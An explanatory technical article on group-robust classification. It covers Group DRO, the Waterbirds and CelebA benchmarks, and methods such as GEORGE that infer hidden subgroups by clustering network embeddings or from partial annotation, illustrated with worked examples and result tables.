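# Inferring group labels by clustering representations and from partial annotation

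## Why robust training needs group labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs such as photographs, X-rays or online comments into classes. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to make its average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers) small over a set of labelled examples. A model can do well on average and still fail on most members of a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average. The best-known remedy instead trains the model to reduce its loss on the group where it does worst. This requires a group label as well as a class label for every training example, and most datasets don't include group labels. Researchers therefore estimate them, either by clustering the data or by annotating a few examples and predicting the rest.

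### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset on which most of this literature tests its methods. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can get most answers right from the background alone.

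The background is a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A group is a subset of the data on which accuracy is measured separately, and it usually combines one class with one value of a spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two are minority groups, which are rare and have backgrounds that point to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

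Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these data with ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but 60.0% on its worst group. Because the test set has far more birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set, the average weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training examples, or 1.2%, so raising accuracy on them from 60% to 100% would raise the average by less than half a point.

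The same pattern appears with a much smaller network, MobileNetV3-small. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) fitted a logistic classifier to its fixed features and measured 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land against 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

### Training against the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Write $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $i$, $g_i$ for the group of that example and $n_g$ for the size of group $g$. Group DRO then looks for

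$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The group label $g_i$ determines which sum example $i$ enters, so the objective is undefined without it. The trained model takes only the input, so it does not need the label at test time.

Recomputing every group's loss before each update would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues used the fact that the largest of several losses equals the largest weighted average of them, since the best choice of weights puts everything on the worst group. Their algorithm keeps one weight $q_g$ per group and repeats four operations:

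1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, scaled by the new weight $q_g$.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. That group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2, or 0.305. The weights now add up to 1.055, and dividing by that sum leaves 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each other group. If the algorithm instead draws each group ten times, while the loss stays at 2.0 on waterbirds on land and at 0.1 elsewhere, the weight of waterbirds on land rises to 0.69, and most of the learning then goes into that group. For convex losses,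 the procedure provably converges, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

Group DRO has little left to improve when a large network fits every training example, minority groups included, because every group's loss is then near zero. With default settings, it reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it reached only 41.1%, the same as ERM. It did better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early. After tuning, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds against 63.7% for ERM, and 88.9% on CelebA against 47.8%, though its average accuracy was two to four points lower.

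A simpler remedy, drawing examples from every group equally often, reached 88.0% and 83.3% on the same two datasets, but it needs the same group labels in training. Tuning also required group labels, even for ERM, because each model was chosen by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, the held-out data used to compare versions of a model.

### The benchmarks

Seven datasets recur in this literature. Sagawa and colleagues set up the first three in the table below as tests of group robustness. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) added U-MNIST and the ISIC skin images, and *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) added U-CIFAR10.

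| Benchmark | Classes | What defines the groups | A rare or difficult group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 faces |
| MultiNLI | second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | negation word in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with a negation, of 206,175 pairs |
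| CivilComments | toxic, not toxic | mention of a demographic identity | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity, of 269,038 comments |
| U-MNIST | digit below 5, digit 5 or above | the digit | the 8s, 1.2% of their class |
| U-CIFAR10 | animal, vehicle | the ten original categories | airplanes, cut to 5% of their number |
| ISIC | benign, malignant | coloured patch in the image; need for a biopsy | benign lesions that needed a biopsy, 23% of their class |

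About 6% of the blond faces in CelebA are men, so hair colour is correlated with gender, much as bird type is with background. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing". According to the group counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), 11,158 of the 14,671 training pairs with a negation (about 76%) are contradictions.

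The CivilComments evaluation crosses toxicity with eight identities, which gives 16 groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that these groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. Many methods therefore train on a coarser version with four groups (toxic or not, any identity or none). The table's count is for that version and comes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023).

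U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 have no spurious attribute. Their groups are subclasses, unlabelled subdivisions of a class, and one subclass is hard to classify mainly because it is rare. ISIC has both a spurious attribute and a hard subclass. About half the benign lesions appear beside a brightly coloured patch, which a model can use to identify them as benign. Papers report AUC on this dataset, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Sohoni and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.957 overall for an ERM model, 0.922 on the benign lesions without a patch and 0.875 on those that had needed a biopsy.

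Some test groups are also small. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, so a worst-group accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

### Why the labels are missing

The most obvious reason group labels may be missing is that assigning them can take knowledge and time. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) observe in *Addressing Hidden Stratification* that most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but naming the breed is harder. Privacy is another reason. A company that wants to know whether its model works equally well for all ethnic groups may not be allowed, or may not want, to record its users' ethnicity.

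Sometimes nobody knows that the group exists. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognized subsets of cases that affect how a model trains and performs. Their main case is a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on the cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

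Four in five test cases had a drain. The headline figure therefore mostly described patients already treated, while the model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. A model can fail this way without using a shortcut. On hip fractures, the same authors found a sensitivity (the share of true cases the model catches) of 0.981 overall but 0.900 on subtle fractures, which are rare and hard to see.

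Splitting the results by the attributes a hospital records may not reveal the cause of a performance gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between male and female patients in pneumothorax classification. The records included patients' sex but not whether they had drains. When the authors balanced the data by the presence of drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that reliance on drains had caused much of it. Newer kinds of model still have the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports performance collapses on particular findings in models that read images and text together.

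### Two ways to supply them

To infer groups by clustering, one trains an ordinary ERM model, embeds the examples of each class, splits them into clusters and treats each cluster as a group. An embedding is the vector by which a network represents an input, usually the activations before its last layer. GEORGE, the method of *No Subclass Left Behind*, works this way. The hope is that the clusters match real groups, as they partly did when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the embeddings of the pneumothorax cases. Drains were present in 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, although the model had never received a drain label.

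In partial annotation, people label the groups of a small set of examples, and a predictor trained on that set assigns pseudo group labels to the rest. BARACK and SSA (*Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) both work this way. Unlike clustering, this approach requires knowing which attribute to label. Practitioners already use it when they know the attribute. CheXpert, another chest X-ray collection, has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain detector on a labelled subset, ran it over all the frontal images and discarded the uncertain predictions. The detector's test set had 60 images.

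Both routes make mistakes, and two numbers describe them. Purity is the share of an inferred group that belongs to the true group it stands for; papers often call it precision. Recall is the share of a true group that ends up in the matching inferred group. Take the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set and an invented method that splits them in two:

| | Truly on land | Truly on water | Total |
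|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred "on land" | 48 | 152 | 200 |
| Inferred "on water" | 8 | 905 | 913 |
| Total | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Recall for waterbirds on land is 48/56, or 86%, but purity is 48/200, or 24%. The method misplaces about 14% of the birds on each background, but the majority group is so much larger that its misplaced birds make up three quarters of the inferred minority group. The inferred labels' overall accuracy of 86% does not reflect this low purity.

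### Baselines that do not match

Papers compare their methods with ERM but report different accuracies for it. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 60.0% at default settings and 63.7% after tuning in Sagawa and colleagues, 60.6% in *BARACK*, 63.3% in *No Subclass Left Behind*, and 72.6% in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, which takes its figure from an earlier paper by other authors.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of checkpoint, the point in training from which the model is kept. Sohoni and colleagues tested this on ERM in *No Subclass Left Behind*. Selecting checkpoints by two versions of average validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracies of 63.3% and 60.7%, while selecting by true worst-group accuracy gave 68.8%. Training settings matter even more. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large parameters,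 and to 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data.

Papers also don't all use the same copy of the data. The usual validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses one with 13, so a single bird changes the accuracy on that group by almost eight points. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 1,018 training waterbirds on water, while others list 1,057.

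A method that scores 76% beats the lowest of the default or tuned baselines by 16 points and the highest by less than 4. Only comparisons within one table are safe, and even there the rule for selecting the model needs checking. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) keeps the model from the last pass through the data for methods without group annotations, but uses group labels to pick the best pass for the others.

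## Clustering each class to recover hidden subclasses

Clustering doesn't require anyone to know in advance which groups a dataset contains. It relies on the guess that a neural network trained only to tell waterbirds from landbirds will also give different embeddings to the waterbirds it classifies well and the ones it classifies badly. In GEORGE (2020, revised 2022), Sohoni and colleagues argue for this guess and give a procedure that uses it.

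### Why a weak subclass should stand apart

The last layer of a classifier receives only the embedding, so the classifier's accuracy can differ between two subclasses of the same class only if their embeddings are distributed differently. A larger gap in accuracy means the two distributions are further apart.

This can be made exact. Let $S$ be the region of embedding space where the classifier predicts the correct class, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of the two subclasses. The accuracies are then $x = P_A(S)$ and $y = P_B(S)$, and

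$$\max_{R}\ \lvert P_A(R) - P_B(R)\rvert \ \ge\ x - y,$$

where $R$ ranges over all regions of the space. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, some region holds a share of one subclass at least 30 points larger than its share of the other.

Even a crude split into correctly and wrongly classified examples carries information about the subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues give an example with two subclasses of equal size, where the classifier is 90% accurate on the easy one and 60% accurate on the hard one. With 100 examples of each, it gets 150 right, 60% of them from the easy subclass, and 50 wrong, 80% of them from the hard subclass.

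Errors identify the hard subclass less well when it is rare. Suppose it makes up 5% of a class of 1,000 examples and the accuracies stay the same. The classifier then gets 95 common examples and 20 rare ones wrong. The rare subclass makes up 17% of the errors, compared with 5% of the class, but most errors still belong to the common subclass, and 30 of the 50 rare examples are not among the errors.

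The argument implies only that the proportions differ somewhere in the space. The subclasses may still overlap heavily, and an algorithm without labels may not find the boundary between them. The accuracy gap between subclasses must also exist on the data being clustered, but a large network often fits every training example, which leaves no gap. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE starts from a network trained with a strong penalty on large parameters. The GEORGE paper reports that this spreads the examples further apart along the direction that determines the loss.

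They also construct a case in which ERM fails and the rare subclass is easy to see. Each example has two coordinates. In the positive class, most examples lie near (4, 4) and a small fraction α lies near (−4, 2). In the negative class, most lie near (−4, −4) and the same fraction lies near (4, −2). As α shrinks, a regularized linear classifier trained with ERM approaches equal weights on both coordinates, because this best separates the two large subclasses. It gives a common positive a score of 4 + 4 = 8 and a rare positive −4 + 2 = −2, so it misclassifies the rare positive.

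Group DRO learns a different classifier, $-x_1 + 4x_2$, which outputs 12 for both kinds of positive and −12 for both kinds of negative. In the limit, ERM misclassifies almost every rare example, while Group DRO classifies almost all of them correctly. The rare positives lie more than eight units from the common ones, with a spread of only α around each centre, so a clustering algorithm could infer the group labels that Group DRO needs.

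### The GEORGE procedure

GEORGE has to decide how many clusters each class contains without looking at any true subclass labels. It uses the silhouette score, which measures how well an example fits its own cluster. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other examples in its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the examples in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

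An example at an average distance of 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the nearest other one scores 0.75. A score near 0 means that the example lies on a border, and a negative score means that it lies closer to another cluster than to its own. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the class labels with ERM. Train a second one with much stronger regularization and keep the one whose embeddings give the higher silhouette score. On Waterbirds, the weight decay (the penalty on large parameters) is 0.0001 for the ordinary network and 1 for the strongly regularized one.
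2. Run the training and validation examples through the network and save their embeddings.
3. Separate the embeddings by class. All clustering happens within a class.
4. Reduce the embeddings to a few numbers. One option is UMAP, an algorithm that places points in a low-dimensional space so that close neighbours stay close. The other is the "loss component", a single number that gives an example's position on the axis perpendicular to the decision boundary. The silhouette score decides between them.
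5. Cluster each class with every number of clusters $k$ from 2 to 10 and keep the clustering with the highest average silhouette score. The authors compared several algorithms and settled on Gaussian mixtures, which model each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud.
6. Over-cluster, by splitting every cluster into five sub-clusters.
7. Filter the sub-clusters. Keep one as a new cluster only if its examples score higher than they did in the original clustering and if it contains more than a small minimum number of examples. Otherwise, leave its examples in the original cluster.
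8. Assign the validation examples to the clusters found on the training set. Then train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Sohoni and colleagues released code that includes their experiment configurations. They used the same UMAP settings and the same five-way split on every dataset, and chose the five-way split by looking at the resulting clusters.

GEORGE skips much of this procedure on Waterbirds and CelebA. The silhouette score favoured the loss component on both benchmarks, so GEORGE clustered one number per example. It also left out steps 6 and 7, because splitting a single axis tended to cut it into strange intervals. The authors note that clustering on the loss component comes close to picking out the examples that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong, and they call it a crude but effective heuristic for data with a strong spurious attribute. The Waterbirds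 and CelebA results are therefore evidence about grouping by error, while the U-MNIST and ISIC results, which used two UMAP coordinates, test the full procedure.

### Small clusters and the number of clusters

Sohoni and colleagues first tried plain k-means and Gaussian mixtures, but found that both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious problem because the small clusters are often the rare subclasses on which the model fails.

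K-means can split a common subclass in two and fail to separate a rare one. It aims to minimise the total squared distance between the examples and their cluster centres. For example, a class might have 990 common examples and 10 rare ones, where each subclass has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the subclass centres lie 6 apart, so the two barely overlap. With two clusters, the correct split leaves a total of about 1,000 along the line that joins the centres. Cutting the common subclass in half and adding the rare examples to the nearer half leaves only about 635, so the wrong split fits the k-means objective better. A Gaussian mixture can make a similar mistake, since every example counts equally in its fit, and using a spare component to model the shape of the large subclass may improve the fit more than using it to cover ten points.

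With three clusters, splitting the common subclass in half and giving the rare subclass its own cluster leaves about 370, while splitting the common subclass into three pieces, one of which also holds the rare examples, leaves about 418. The larger $k$ therefore exposes the rare subclass, but it also splits the common one unnecessarily. In its last two clustering steps, GEORGE over-clusters to expose the small cluster, then applies a filter meant to undo splits that do not make the clusters tighter.

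Simply fixing a large $k$ would avoid the search, but performance depends on the value. Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number of clusters per class on U-MNIST and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 95.0 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 90.8 |

The best of these values, five, is also the true number of subclasses, since each class in U-MNIST contains five digits. With two clusters, several digits have to share a cluster, and the rare 8s can end up in one made up mostly of other digits. With 100, single digits are split across many clusters, and accuracy falls below ERM's 93.9%. A small cluster can have a high loss by chance, and Group DRO then focuses on a meaningless group. Small clusters also make the measured worst-cluster accuracy unstable and too pessimistic. The trends were similar on the paper's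 other datasets.

The automatic search reached 95.7% on U-MNIST, slightly below the 96.3% with five clusters, though the difference is about the size of the reported uncertainty. The search saves the user from guessing $k$ but does not clearly beat a good guess.

### What the clusters contained

To check whether the clusters matched real subclasses, Sohoni and colleagues repeated the first stage with different random seeds. In each run, they found the cluster that best matched each known weak subclass and computed that cluster's purity and recall on the training set. The table gives the purity and recall levels that the matching cluster reached or exceeded in the stated share of runs.

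| Benchmark | Weak subclass | Share of its class | Share of runs | Purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| U-MNIST | the digit 8 | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| ISIC | benign, no patch | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ISIC | benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

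On Waterbirds, a recall of 0.91 means the cluster contains about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its purity is 0.19, so it has about 270 birds, and more than 200 of them are waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are still almost four times as common in the cluster as in the class as a whole. On CelebA, the share of blond men rises only from 6% in the class to 14% in the matching cluster, which would hold roughly 8,700 faces, about 1,200 of them blond men.

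Recall is low for ISIC images without a patch because GEORGE often divided them among several clusters. Merging those clusters raises recall above 0.97 while purity stays above 0.99. In 70% of the runs, at least 77% of the images in one no-patch cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, against less than 7% in every other cluster. This subclass had not been defined beforehand and was identified afterwards from a metadata field that records how doctors confirmed each diagnosis.

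The biopsy cluster matters in practice because a screening model flags lesions that score above a threshold. If a hospital used overall results to set one threshold that catches a chosen share of cancers, the model would catch a smaller share among cases that resemble those in the biopsy cluster. Finding the cluster reveals this problem even if nobody retrains the model.

On U-MNIST, GEORGE split the 7s into two handwriting styles in 60% of the runs, and it often found a small cluster rich in 7s with a stroke through the stem. Accuracy on these crossed 7s was below 90%, lower than on any digit as a whole. The ten digit labels could not have revealed this weakness. Someone still has to look at the images in a cluster and recognize what they share, because the algorithm returns only a cluster number.

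These figures come from the 2022 revision. In the 2020 version by Sohoni and colleagues, the cluster for the digit 8 reached a purity of 0.81 and a recall of 0.80 in every run. In the revision, it reached 0.54 and 0.74 in 80% of runs. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures were nearly the same in both versions. Recovering a very small subclass therefore seems to depend on details of the experiment.

### Worst-group accuracy

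The second stage tests whether clusters this impure are good enough to train on. The table compares ERM and GEORGE with Group DRO trained on the true (oracle) group labels. The ISIC rows give AUC on the named subclass.

| Benchmark | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO, oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (%) | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| U-MNIST (%) | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| CelebA (%) | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
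| ISIC, no patch (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The Waterbirds oracle figure comes from the conference version, which reports the same worst-group accuracies for ERM and GEORGE on that dataset as the revision does.

GEORGE closes about 47% of the gap between ERM and the oracle on Waterbirds, 62% on U-MNIST and 27% on CelebA. Its average accuracy is 1.6 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds and 1.1 points lower on CelebA. Part of the gain comes from keeping the checkpoint with the best worst-cluster accuracy on the validation set, but GEORGE still beats ERM on all three datasets when both use true group labels to choose the checkpoint.

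Sohoni and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the clusters themselves were responsible for GEORGE's gains. One used Group DRO with the classes as groups, and the other used random groups within each class, with the same sizes as the true subclasses. On CelebA, the default GEORGE did poorly even against these controls, and Sohoni and colleagues say its clustering does a bad job of identifying the subclasses there. Its 13-point gain over ERM on CelebA is weak evidence for clustering, because Group DRO with uninformative groups also improves on ERM. The training settings also differed, since every Group DRO run on CelebA used a weight decay a thousand times that of the ERM baseline. Clustering the embeddings of a network pretrained on a much larger image collection brought performance on CelebA close to the oracle's.

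On ISIC, the clusters were good, but the second stage didn't improve on ERM. Group DRO with the true patch labels didn't either, and it didn't noticeably reduce the training loss on the subclass it was meant to improve. The authors suspect that these lesions are inherently hard and that no classifier of this kind can do much better on them. The 2020 version reported a gain on the biopsy subclass, from 0.872 to 0.881, but the gain shrank to 0.001 with more runs.

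### Objections and limits

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Sohoni and colleagues' paper questioned the method. One found the clustering step intricate and could not tell where it came from or how much the results depended on its details. The appendix gives reasons for the individual steps, mainly the need to choose $k$ automatically and to catch small clusters. Sohoni and colleagues still call the clustering a clear place for improvement and list flaws in the silhouette score. On CelebA, for example, the score was lower for the pretrained embeddings that worked best than for those that worked badly. The score is high for tight, well-separated clusters, but these may be unrelated to the model's failures, and useful clusters may be loose.

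The same reviewer doubted that the proof of fast convergence for Gaussian subclasses mattered in practice. The authors added a simulation in which an error term shrank as $n^{-0.507}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, close to the predicted $n^{-0.5}$. This confirms the formula on synthetic data with a known distribution, but doesn't show that the embeddings of real subclasses are Gaussian.

The paper names two causes of weak subclasses, imbalance and inherent hardness, and GEORGE addresses only imbalance. If a subclass overlaps with another class in the data themselves, the remedies are a more expressive model or more informative inputs, and that problem is outside the paper's scope. A user cannot tell from a weak cluster alone which cause applies. On ISIC, the cause became clear only after training with true labels had also failed.

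The same reviewer worried about training time. On Waterbirds, ERM took 90 minutes, clustering 1 minute and Group DRO 91 minutes. On CelebA, the three stages took 177, 17 and 179 minutes. The total is about twice the time of ERM alone, and almost all of the extra time goes to training the second network. With a shorter second stage, the method kept more than 70% of the improvement on both datasets in 1.3 times the training time of ERM. The reviewer accepted this answer and raised the score.

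The first reviewer noted that all the experiments had two classes, and this was still true of the 2022 revision. The authors argue that the method applies in principle to any number of classes and subclasses, but how well it works with more than two classes remained an open question.

Wrong class labels cause a different problem. An image of an 8 labelled "below 5" is likely to sit far from the rest of its supposed class and have a high loss, just like an image from a rare subclass. Sohoni and colleagues corrupted some class labels and found that GEORGE still beat ERM on U-MNIST and ISIC if it discarded small clusters, but only when each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had members. They did not try this on Waterbirds, where even a very low error rate would be too high because waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the data. If users have a small set of examples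 with trusted class labels, they suggest checking which clusters those examples fall into, since a cluster with almost none of them probably consists of labelling errors.

### Later clustering methods

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, kept the first stage simple and changed how the clusters are used in training. They train an ordinary network for a long time (100 epochs, or passes through the data) and group its embeddings within each class into a preset number of clusters. They call the clusters pseudo-attributes because each should correspond to a value of some hidden attribute, such as gender. On CelebA, they found that faces with the same hair colour and gender lie close together in the embedding space, although the network had received no gender labels.

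The second network then minimizes a weighted average loss. Every example in cluster $k$ gets the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{\text{number of examples in cluster } k}.$$

Suppose one cluster has 1,000 examples with an average loss of 0.1 and another has 50 examples with an average loss of 1. Each example in the large cluster gets a weight of 0.0001, and each example in the small one gets 0.02, which is 200 times as much. A cluster's total weight equals its average loss (0.1 and 1 here) regardless of its size, so a small cluster of easy examples gets no extra total weight. The method updates the weights gradually during training. Group DRO can put nearly all its weight on the worst cluster, while this scheme weights every cluster in proportion to its average loss.

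Seo and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with 22 different target attributes, using gender as the hidden attribute each time. For hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.0% with ERM to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for Group DRO with true gender labels. The average over all 22 tasks rose from 39.9% to 69.8%, compared with 69.7% for Group DRO. The clustering method outperformed Group DRO on 11 of the 22 tasks.

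The average hides large differences in both directions. On arched eyebrows, the inferred clusters gave 54.4% and the true labels 69.4%. On heavy makeup, the clusters gave 39.8% and the true labels only 21.4%. Beating the oracle on a task like heavy makeup is weak evidence that the clusters are good, because Group DRO itself did badly there, scoring 4 points above ERM.

Seo and colleagues say that earlier unsupervised methods such as GEORGE work well on small artificial datasets but improve little on realistic ones like CelebA. The hair colour results are consistent with this. From a nearly identical ERM baseline, GEORGE reached 53.7% and their method reached 82.5%. However, the two methods use different weights and also cluster different embeddings. GEORGE reduced each face to one number from a strongly regularized network, while Seo and colleagues clustered in the embedding space of a fully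 trained one, so the comparison cannot show which difference produced the improvement.

A cluster can also stand for a value of the spurious attribute itself. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) uses clusters this way, without group weights. It adds a penalty on the embedding, called EnD, to the ordinary training loss. EnD needs a bias label for every example, so the method uses cluster numbers as the labels. The penalty suppresses the real spurious attribute only to the extent that the clusters match it. Like every approach in this family, the method is vulnerable to clusters that track a harmless feature, because the penalty then targets that feature instead.

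Other work changes what the algorithm clusters. ExMap, a method cited in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), uses explainability heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) runs k-means directly on the pixels of the whole training set, without using a trained network or separating the classes. The goal is to compress a dataset into a few synthetic images per class while treating demographic groups fairly.

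Clustering pixels doesn't show which group each cluster represents, so the method uses partial annotation to label the clusters. It assumes that between 5% and 75% of the examples have known group labels, finds the most common label among those examples in each cluster, and gives it to the cluster's unlabelled examples. On the more complex image datasets CIFAR10-S and BFFHQ, the final results fell further behind those with complete labels, and the authors conclude that the recovered groups are less reliable there. Pixels directly reflect colour and brightness, so k-means has a fair chance of finding a group that differs in background colour but is much less likely to find one that differs in something like age.

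*ProME* (2026) infers its groups from class prototypes, the average embedding of each class, and needs no group labels on the training set. However, it uses a validation set with group annotations to compare candidates, tune the regularization, repair the final classifier and select the model. Its claim to work "without group labels" is therefore narrower than that of GEORGE, which used none for training or selection. A fair comparison would have to account for ProME's annotated validation examples.

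*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses the model's mistakes instead of clustering. It describes the common strategy for data without group labels as training a biased model, inferring the groups from its predictions, and then using those groups to train a robust model. In the simplest version, called JTT, the inferred minority group is the set of training examples that an ERM model misclassifies, and those examples get extra weight when the second model is trained.

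The quality of the groups then depends on how strongly the first model relies on the spurious attribute. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* deliberately increases that reliance by removing the directions that represent the classes from each input's features. The biased model has to classify from the remaining information, and the method uses it to predict group labels. GEORGE uses the same idea for Waterbirds and CelebA, where it groups examples by a single number, how far they fall on the wrong side of an ordinary model's decision boundary.

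## Choosing which embeddings to cluster

A clustering algorithm can separate two groups only if their embeddings lie apart. On CelebA, GEORGE clustered a single number per face and gained 13 points of worst-group accuracy over ERM. The gain rose to 47 points when Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from a network pretrained on other images and used those clusters in the second stage. The same change worsened results on every other benchmark they tried.

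### What each embedding keeps

| Embedding | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Last embedding of the task-trained network | features that helped predict the class, including shortcuts | much of what did not help |
| Its component perpendicular to the decision boundary | how strongly the network favours one class | every difference that leaves the score unchanged |
| Embedding from early in training | the features the network learns first, often the spurious attribute | features it learns later |
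| Self-supervised embedding | what stays the same when an image is cropped or recoloured | much of what cropping and recolouring change |
| Embedding from large-scale pretraining on labelled images (BiT) | features that tell many everyday categories apart | differences that the pretraining labels ignored |
| Embedding from images paired with text (CLIP) | what captions tend to mention | what captions rarely mention |

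The first three embeddings come from training on the task, so they reflect what the classifier relies on. The other three represent the images more generally and contain no information about which features cause the classifier's errors.

The component perpendicular to the decision boundary discards the most information. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for the bird's shape and one for the background, and the classifier adds them to get its score for "waterbird". A clear waterbird on water at (2, 2) scores 4. A clear waterbird on land at (2, −2) scores 0, and so does a waterbird on water whose shape is hidden by reeds, at (−2, 2). The two birds that score 0 are far apart in the full embedding but have the same perpendicular component, so clustering on that component puts them in the same low-scoring cluster. This mixing may explain why GEORGE's clusters have low purity on Waterbirds.

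Discarding this much information can still help. On Waterbirds, the single number gave much better worst-group accuracy than UMAP coordinates computed from the full embedding. Combining the two representations made performance worse.

The best layer to cluster varies by network and isn't always the last. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on broad classes and tested how well clustering recovered the narrower categories inside them. Recovery was best near the end of a ResNet-50, but in VGG-16, an older image network, it was best at the first of the three fully connected layers. Architecture also affects how well the groups separate. On one class of U-MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues found that a small convolutional network separated the digits clearly, while a network made only of fully connected layers separated them much less.

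### The GEORGE-BiT experiment

For the GEORGE-BiT variant, Sohoni and colleagues replaced the first ERM network with a ResNet-50 from BiT, a family of image networks that Google researchers pretrained on very large image collections. They kept the second stage the same. They ran every face through the pretrained network, took the 2,048 numbers before its last layer as the embedding, and clustered the embeddings within each class by k-means. Reducing the embeddings with UMAP first gave somewhat worse results.

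| CelebA | GEORGE, default | GEORGE-BiT | Group DRO, oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity for blond men | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Recall for blond men | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 53.7 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 94.6 | 91.5 | 92.8 |

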